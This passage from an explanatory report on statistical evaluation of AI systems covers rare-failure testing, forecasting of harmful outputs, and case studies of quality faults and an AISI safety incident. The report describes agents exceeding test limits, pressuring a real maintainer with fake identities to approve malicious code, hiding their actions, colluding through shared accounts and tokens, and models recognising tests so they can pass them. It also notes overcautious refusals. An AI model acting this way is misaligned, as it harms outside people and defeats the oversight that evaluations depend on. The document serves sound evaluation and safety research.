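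That prior describes the worst case consistent with what the assessor has said. Nobody would seriously hold it, and Salako and Muhammad don't suggest that anyone should. The assessor can shorten the test by specifying her beliefs in more detail, but she needs evidence for the details. She may sometimes have reason to think the software has no faults, and then a long clean record can make her nearly certain of it. That belief is hard to defend for a language model that samples its words at random, because almost any output has some probability.

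### What one failure does to the claim

To show that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no failure. If she wants to allow for one failure, she needs the probability that a system with a 1% failure rate fails at most once in n trials:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1).

This first drops below 5% at 473 trials. Allowing for two failures takes 628.

She has to choose one of these plans before she starts. Suppose she plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing the first 299 trials. It has another 2.6% chance of failing once among them and then passing the next 174. Its total chance of passing the test is therefore 7.6%, or 9.3% if she would also extend the test to 628 trials after a second failure.

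A streak of 299 passes shows little about safety if the team restarted the count after each failure and kept testing until it reached 299. Any system that doesn't fail every time will eventually produce such a streak.

| True failure rate | Chance that the first 299 trials all pass | Average number of trials until 299 pass in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | about 700 |
| 1% | 5% | about 1,900 |
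| 2% | 0.2% | about 21,000 |
| 3% | 0.01% | about 300,000 |

A developer with cheap automated tests could easily run 21,000 trials. She would then have a clean streak from a system that fails twice as often as the streak suggests. If she reported only the streak, her readers could not tell that the failure rate was higher.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers what to do if the software in a nuclear reactor's protection system fails during testing. The utility company had offered to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. This takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. One proposal was to repair the fault after any failure and repeat the full test. This ignores the failure, which may be a sign of generally poor work,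 though it looks strict because the software gets no credit for the demands it handled before failing.

Littlewood and Wright instead count every trial, including those before a failure. They start from a uniform prior and calculate how many trials would make it 99% probable that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That takes 4,602 trials with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. Only the total number of trials and the number of failures matter. If the first failure comes on trial 1,000, the software must pass another 5,635 in a row, more than the 4,602 it needed at the start. If it comes on trial 4,602, another 2,033 are enough.

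For a limit of 1% and a probability of 95%, the same method gives totals of 298, 472 and 627 trials, each one trial fewer than in the fixed plans. An evaluator who sees her first failure on trial 100 would therefore need 372 more passes.

This rule limits the probability that the failure rate is too high, given the evaluator's prior and everything she has seen. That probability doesn't depend on why she stopped testing, but it is only as reliable as her prior. The rule also doesn't restore the original 95% guarantee, since a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would still be cleared more than 5% of the time. To limit the chance of wrongly clearing a system at every failure rate above 1%, she needs a method designed for sequential monitoring, such as an e-process.

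Littlewood and Wright prefer a second rule, which sets a target for the chance that a given number of future trials will all pass. This is closer to what users care about, but it requires more extra trials after a failure than the first rule does. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after r failures in n trials is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure roughly doubles this rate, so the evaluator needs about twice as many trials in total to bring it back down. For a 99% chance that the next 46 trials pass, the evaluator needs 4,602 trials in total with no failures, 9,229 with one and 13,855 with two. Even if the first failure comes on the last trial of the first test, the second test must be longer than the first. Under Salako and Muhammad's worst-case prior, the total with one failure is 52,320.

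Both rules assume that repairing the fault leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is cautious in that it ignores any improvement from the repair. But Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could make the software much worse, which their model leaves out. This omission is serious for AI systems because developers often repair a model by training it further, which can make it worse at some tasks even if its average pass rate rises, as in the earlier banking example. After such a repair, an evaluator could require a complete new test or the remaining trials under Littlewood and Wright's rule, whichever is longer.

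### When the trials are not independent

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. In the earlier example of 300 trials on 30 tasks, the effective sample size was only 55. If all 300 pass, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/55, or about 5.5%, instead of 1%.

The 5.5% limit is only approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. If each task either always passes or always fails, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30 trials, one per task, and the limit is about 10%. The evaluator would learn more by trying 300 different tasks once each.

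The evaluator also can't estimate from a clean record how strongly failures would cluster within tasks. If every trial passes, the results don't vary, and the formula for the within-task correlation divides zero by zero. She could use a correlation from an older version of the system that sometimes failed, or from a milder kind of failure that happens more often. The dangerous failures might cluster differently, so she should try several values and see how much the upper limit on the failure rate changes.

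*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative Bayesian approach to tests that may be correlated, looking for the most pessimistic claim that fits the evidence. Salako and Muhammad report that in such analyses, small departures from independence can greatly affect the conclusion.

### Passes under the wrong conditions

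Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that one user may find it much less reliable than another does. In the reactor case, everyone agreed that the utility's simulator produced demands representative of real ones. Such agreement is much harder to get for a general-purpose AI system, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

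Suppose a certain date format always makes a system fail and appears in one real task in 10,000. If the evaluator draws her test tasks at random from real use, she has a 97% chance of missing the format in 300 trials and a 5% chance of missing it in 30,000. If she writes the tasks herself and never uses that format, she will miss the failure no matter how many trials she runs.

An evaluator can allow for the kinds of task her test leaves out by estimating what share of real use they make up. If that share is 2%, the system might fail on all of it. After 300 passes, her upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 3%, which is 1% for the part she tested plus 2% for the rest. More passes on the same kinds of task cannot bring that limit below 2%.

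A system might also behave differently when it recognises a test, perhaps from an obviously invented company name. For example, suppose a system recognises nine tests in ten and always passes those, but fails 10% of the time otherwise. It would fail 1% of tests overall, so it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, it would fail ten times as often.

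If an unsafe system recognises every test and behaves safely whenever it is tested, it will pass them all, just as a safe system would. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the passes don't change the odds between them, whether there are 300 or three million. More trials can help only if the system can't tell them from real use.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

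The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. But a language model that gave a safe answer may have had a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a harmful one, and researchers can sometimes measure that chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the query's elicitation probability and uses it to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

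A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Someone with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues do this for every query in the test, then convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect such a line. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the original probability for the worst query.

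In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
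| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% | forecast |

An evaluator could see no harmful answers in her test and still forecast that at least one query in deployment will produce harmful answers fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of just the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for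 the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the instructions to the model instead of the queries. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

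An unusual test set can also distort the method's estimates, because they rely on the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while real ones may involve billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the method doesn't solve the problem of untested triggers. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal would pose another problem.

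Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling is expensive when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues make it cheaper with importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered copy, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

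Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. About 250 of 500 samples would be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000 for the original model's rate of harmful answers. If the evaluator had sampled 500 answers from the original model and seen nothing harmful, the rule of three would have given only an upper limit of 0.6%.

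Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The 74% figure depends heavily on the grader, which was also a language model. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model were perfectly safe.

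Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. An evaluator who tested only the original wording could collect thousands of passes and learn almost nothing about the rewordings.

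Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

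The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models or multi-turn conversations. When they compared its estimates with direct counts from 10,000 samples, they left out requests that produced no harmful answer in those samples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures, where evaluators would need it most.

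## How have clustered failures been caught or missed?

Anthropic has twice published a detailed account of faults that made its Claude models perform worse for some users. Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it, and the failures were so unevenly spread that some users had long streaks of them while others saw nothing wrong. AISI has published a similar account of a safety test in which AI agents went beyond the limits AISI had intended. Both organisations investigated their own work, so outsiders can't check most of the figures.

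### Misrouted requests in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature that let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

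Routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. A user could therefore get repeated poor answers while a colleague asking similar questions had no trouble.

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the right servers failed 10% of requests and the wrong ones failed 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average pass rate would fall by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points. By the earlier batch-size formula, an evaluator would need about 556,000 trials before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. In the worst hour, the average would fall by 3.2 points. Detecting that would take only about 1,600 trials per batch, but she would have to run the whole second batch within that hour.

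An evaluator who knew which server had handled each trial could compare the two kinds of server directly. If their failure rates were 10% and 30%, about 60 trials on each would be enough to detect the difference. Only Anthropic could have made this comparison, because users can't see which server answers them.

The same invented failure rates help explain why complaints were a poor guide at first. Anthropic writes that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A hypothetical example has 100,000 conversations of twenty requests each. In it, a misrouted conversation stays on the wrong servers throughout, and every user who gets three failures in a row complains.

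| Share of conversations misrouted | Conversations with a streak of three failures | Share of those that were misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,620 | 0% |
| 0.8% | about 1,860 | 13% |
| 16% | about 6,330 | 78% |

In the early weeks, complaints would have risen by only about 15%, and most of the people complaining would have had ordinary bad luck. At the peak, complaints would have nearly quadrupled, and the fault would have caused most of them. The same streak of three failures is weak evidence of misrouting in the early weeks and fairly strong evidence at the peak, because misrouting had become much more common.

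Anthropic also reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is compatible with only a small share of requests being misrouted, since people who use a coding agent make many requests. Someone who started 45 conversations, each with a 0.8% chance of misrouting, would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Neither the share of users affected nor the share of requests affected shows how many people got a long streak of bad answers.

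### Two more faults in the same weeks

Two other faults appeared during the misrouting. One was a configuration error that, from 25 August, occasionally made some Claude models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. A fault like this can be easy to find even if it barely changes the average pass rate. If it spoiled one answer in 10,000, it would lower the pass rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an evaluator who searched 30,000 answers to English questions for stray Thai characters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would raise few false alarms because such characters are very rare in normal answers. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

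The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token. It sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processed together). It also depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A log of such failures looks like chance, and repeating the prompt on an idle test machine might never reproduce them. Anthropic's engineers eventually isolated the fault in a short piece of code that gave wrong results on Google's TPU chips and correct ones on an ordinary processor, a paired comparison in which only the hardware differed. They confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and they removed the faulty code from both. That was a reasonable precaution, because a fault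 that depends on batch size can go undetected in any number of tests run at sizes that don't trigger it.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the three faults. Its evaluations did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a trial can pass despite a bad step. Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's.

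Anthropic also says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and has since developed more sensitive ones. Less noise would help, but the misrouting would still have moved the average very little in its first three weeks. Anthropic also plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. This addresses the fault more directly, because even a precise test can't detect bad routing if it runs on a separate, healthy server.

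Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine traffic change, and Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect the two. The jump gave the engineers an approximate date for the change in quality. With a list of every change to the system, including those nobody expected to affect quality, they could have tried undoing the changes, starting with the most recent.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

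The next episode involved Claude Code, while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Where the failures gathered |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to make answers faster | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
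| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding tasks |

The failure rate may therefore have risen and fallen three times in seven weeks. Methods that look for a single lasting jump are badly suited to this pattern. An evaluator who compared the first days of March with 11 to 15 April would have found little difference, because by then Anthropic had reversed the first two changes and had not yet made the third.

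Anthropic had tested the first change. It found slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits, and judged this a good trade. It changed its mind after users said they would rather have better answers by default. The company had misjudged how much a small loss of quality mattered to its customers, but its statistics were sound.

The second change caused the failures that looked most like streaks. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can check why it made an edit. To save money and time, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour or more. Instead, a bug deleted it again on every later turn of that session. The model worked with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

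How often people encountered this bug depended on how they worked. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, had eleven such idle sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. If the bug lowered the pass rate by 20 points in those sessions, his overall pass rate would have dropped by more than 10 points. Someone who finished every session within the hour would have seen no drop. These two users could have disagreed about whether Claude Code had become worse, even if both described their experience accurately.

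The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

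This bug shows a weakness in the advice to start every trial in a clean context, because fresh sessions would never have triggered it in any number of trials. Evaluators who want to predict how a system behaves in use also need some trials that copy long, interrupted sessions, and they should record how old each session was.

The third change was one instruction in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before a user's request. The instruction was to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no decline in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

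A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the failure rate rose from 20% to 23%, an evaluator would need about 2,900 trials in each of two independent batches for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If she ran both versions of the prompt on the same tasks, and their results differed on a tenth of them, she would need about 870 tasks. A daily test of fifty tasks, such as MarginLab's, would rarely have detected the drop.

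A broad search can also easily find such a drop by chance. Suppose Anthropic had tried twenty evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. Even with a harmless prompt, there would be a 64% chance that at least one evaluation showed a significant result for a given model. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared on both models. If the two models' results were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that at least one evaluation gave a false alarm for both. Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or trials, so its evidence could be much stronger or weaker.

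Anthropic removed the instruction straight away, which was sensible even if the evidence was modest. Deleting a sentence is a minor change, so it required less certainty than withdrawing a model would have.

### What complaints can show

Anthropic was slow to accept that anything was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first, and that it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

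The number of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many people use a product as well as how often it fails. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, so complaints could have risen a great deal with no change in the failure rate. People are also influenced by other people's complaints. Someone who has just read that Claude is getting worse may report a bad session they would otherwise have ignored, so a hundred reports after a popular post are weaker evidence than a hundred from people who hadn't heard about each other's problems.

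VentureBeat (2026) describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that from February the model had been reasoning less, giving up earlier, and editing code before doing enough research. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that one change she cited had hidden the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. If he was right, part of her way of measuring the model had changed, which can make a stable system seem worse, just as a new grader can.

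InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though it did not confirm every claim. The dates fit less well, because a decline that began in February can't have come from changes that began on 4 March. Cherny mentioned that Opus 4.6 began to use "adaptive thinking" by default on 9 February, and this might account for some of what she saw. Her case was strongest where she described particular behaviour, such as the shift towards editing first, because engineers could look for a cause.

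Most of an apparent decline in Opus 4.6's accuracy disappeared when results were compared on the same tasks. On 12 April, the operators of a test called BridgeBench announced that the model's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened it. The outside researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and he attributed the larger swing mostly to a single result that nobody had repeated.

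BridgeBench's operators were right that Claude Code had recently had problems, but their figures did not show it. According to Anthropic's dates, 12 April fell after the company reversed the first two changes and before it made the third. An evaluator who later read Anthropic's account and concluded that the benchmark had detected the problems would be mistaken.

In Fortune, Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign that the quality of Claude's code had suffered. In those tests, Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These are different models, so the figures can't show that either of them got worse over time. Veracode would also need about 39,000 independent tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference between them.

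Investigators can also look into complaints and find only part of the cause. In October 2025, OpenAI's developers examined reports that their coding agent Codex had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. A user then found another fault, present since 1 October, and reported its cause on 8 January 2026, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026). It affected only certain software setups and produced no obvious error messages.

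An average over all users was very unlikely to reveal that fault, but a user with the wrong arrangement would have run into it every working day. Finding no large problem overall doesn't rule out a severe one in a small group, and the best place to look for it is among the people who keep complaining.

### The winter-break hypothesis

Users' complaints about a model can be partly right even when the most popular explanation for the problem is wrong. In late 2023, users said that ChatGPT had become "lazy", refusing tasks or leaving them unfinished. Some suggested that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December.

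The developer Rob Lynch tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models (quoted in Willison, 2023). He gave the model the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt dated May and 477 times with one dated December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of less than one in four million.

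That p-value comes mostly from the large number of trials. It implies that the lengths within each group had a standard deviation of about 630, three times the difference between the averages. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random December answer would be shorter than a random answer from the other group only about 59% of the time, so a user could not have noticed the difference from a few conversations.

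The experiment also measured answer length on one programming task. A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, and 954 trials of one task are weak evidence about other tasks. A tiny p-value also doesn't rule out causes other than the date. If all the trials for one month came first, for instance, a change in the servers between the two batches could have produced the difference. Alternating May and December trials would have prevented that.

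SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce the result and thought the difference was too small for users to notice. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* calls the hypothesis unproven.

Semafor quotes OpenAI acknowledging the complaints and saying it was looking into a fix. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) reports that the company had not updated the model since November and that its chief executive announced an improvement in February. The model may well have been refusing too many requests, but nobody established that the season had anything to do with it.

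### Nineteen actions in ten trials

In safety tests, a few failures can matter more than any average, and evaluators must decide what to count. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions beyond the intended limits, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 trials. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

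If the 19 actions had been independent and equally likely in every trial, the chance of a given trial containing none would be (121/122)^19, or 85.5%. About 18 of the 122 trials (14.5%) would then contain at least one. AISI found actions in only 10, so they were clustered.

Part of the gap could come from differences between the models. The table repeats the calculation for each model separately.

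| Model | Trials | Actions | Trials with an action, expected if actions were independent | Trials with an action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 14.2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 19 | 16.2 | 10 |

Accounting for differences between the models lowers the expected number from about 18 to about 16, which explains only a small part of the gap. If 17 independent actions were spread at random across the 43 Mythos trials, the chance of them all falling in nine or fewer trials would be about 1 in 2,800, so something within the trials must have grouped them.

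AISI reported that the actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and that most arose from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos agent. An agent that sets out to get its code approved may create a false identity, write to the maintainer and then hide what it did. Investigators could count that as one action or several. The number of affected trials is therefore a better basis for estimating how often the behaviour occurs, while the action count is more useful for judging how far an agent went once it had started.

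The totals of 17 and 2 make the difference between the two models with recorded actions look more certain than it is. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in 9 of 43 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 2%, which is valid only if the trials were independent. The clean record of the other five models is even less informative. They had fewer than nine trials each on average, and nine passes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

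Some of the failures may also have shared a cause in the agents' instructions. In a number of trials, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke the limits even when they had the information they needed. To see how much the mistake contributed, an evaluator could compare how often each model broke the limits with and without it. AISI's main report doesn't give these numbers.

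### How AISI noticed

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July and went undetected until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the trials within an hour.

A log of challenges solved and unsolved would not have revealed the problem, because an agent could go beyond its limits whether or not it solved the challenge. AISI had not set up monitoring for out-of-scope behaviour during the test. It now plans to add real-time monitoring that can flag or block such actions, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Nobody scored those evaluations for out-of-scope behaviour, so until the audit is finished, the absence of recorded cases is neither a streak of passes nor evidence that earlier models stayed within their limits.

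A CUSUM or an e-process would have been unsuitable here even if the log had recorded the right outcome. Both raise an alarm only after failures accumulate, but a single attempt to deceive a real person is reason enough to stop the test. Statistics become useful afterwards, to work out whether the cause was one agent, one model or the design of the test.

### When one trial affects another

AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but they could still reach the same public websites. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others working on the challenge and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) reports that this also happened across models, when GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

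This makes the comparison between the models harder to interpret. If GPT-5.6 Sol took one of its actions only because it found the token, its single affected trial partly reflects what the other agent had done. If what one Mythos agent left behind led several later ones to behave the same way, the nine affected trials may include only a few independent decisions to break the limits. An evaluator can use the design effect to account for trials grouped by task or server, but she can't apply it here until she works out which agents influenced which.

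A faulty test environment can produce a similar pattern without any contact between agents. OpenAI describes a separate test by the security company Irregular, in which a configuration error gave the model internet access it should not have had. The target's invented name happened to match a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment. An evaluator who saw only the results might have concluded that several models had become more dangerous at once, when they had all been tested in the same faulty environment.

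The largest known case comes from OpenAI's own testing. An inquiry with the evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined one attack, so they were not independent trials (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Influence between trials can look like a lasting change in the system. Suppose the first forty agents stay within their limits, the forty-first leaves a shortcut on a public page, and every agent after it finds and uses it. The log shows a sharp change point at trial 41, although the model is the same throughout. Repeating the later trials in the same environment would reproduce the failures and seem to confirm that the model had changed. The evaluator should instead remove everything the earlier agents left behind, give each new agent its own copy of the environment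 with no shared place to write, and repeat the test. If the failures stop, the shortcut probably caused them. If they continue at the same rate, the evaluator has to look for another cause, such as a change in the model or the instructions.
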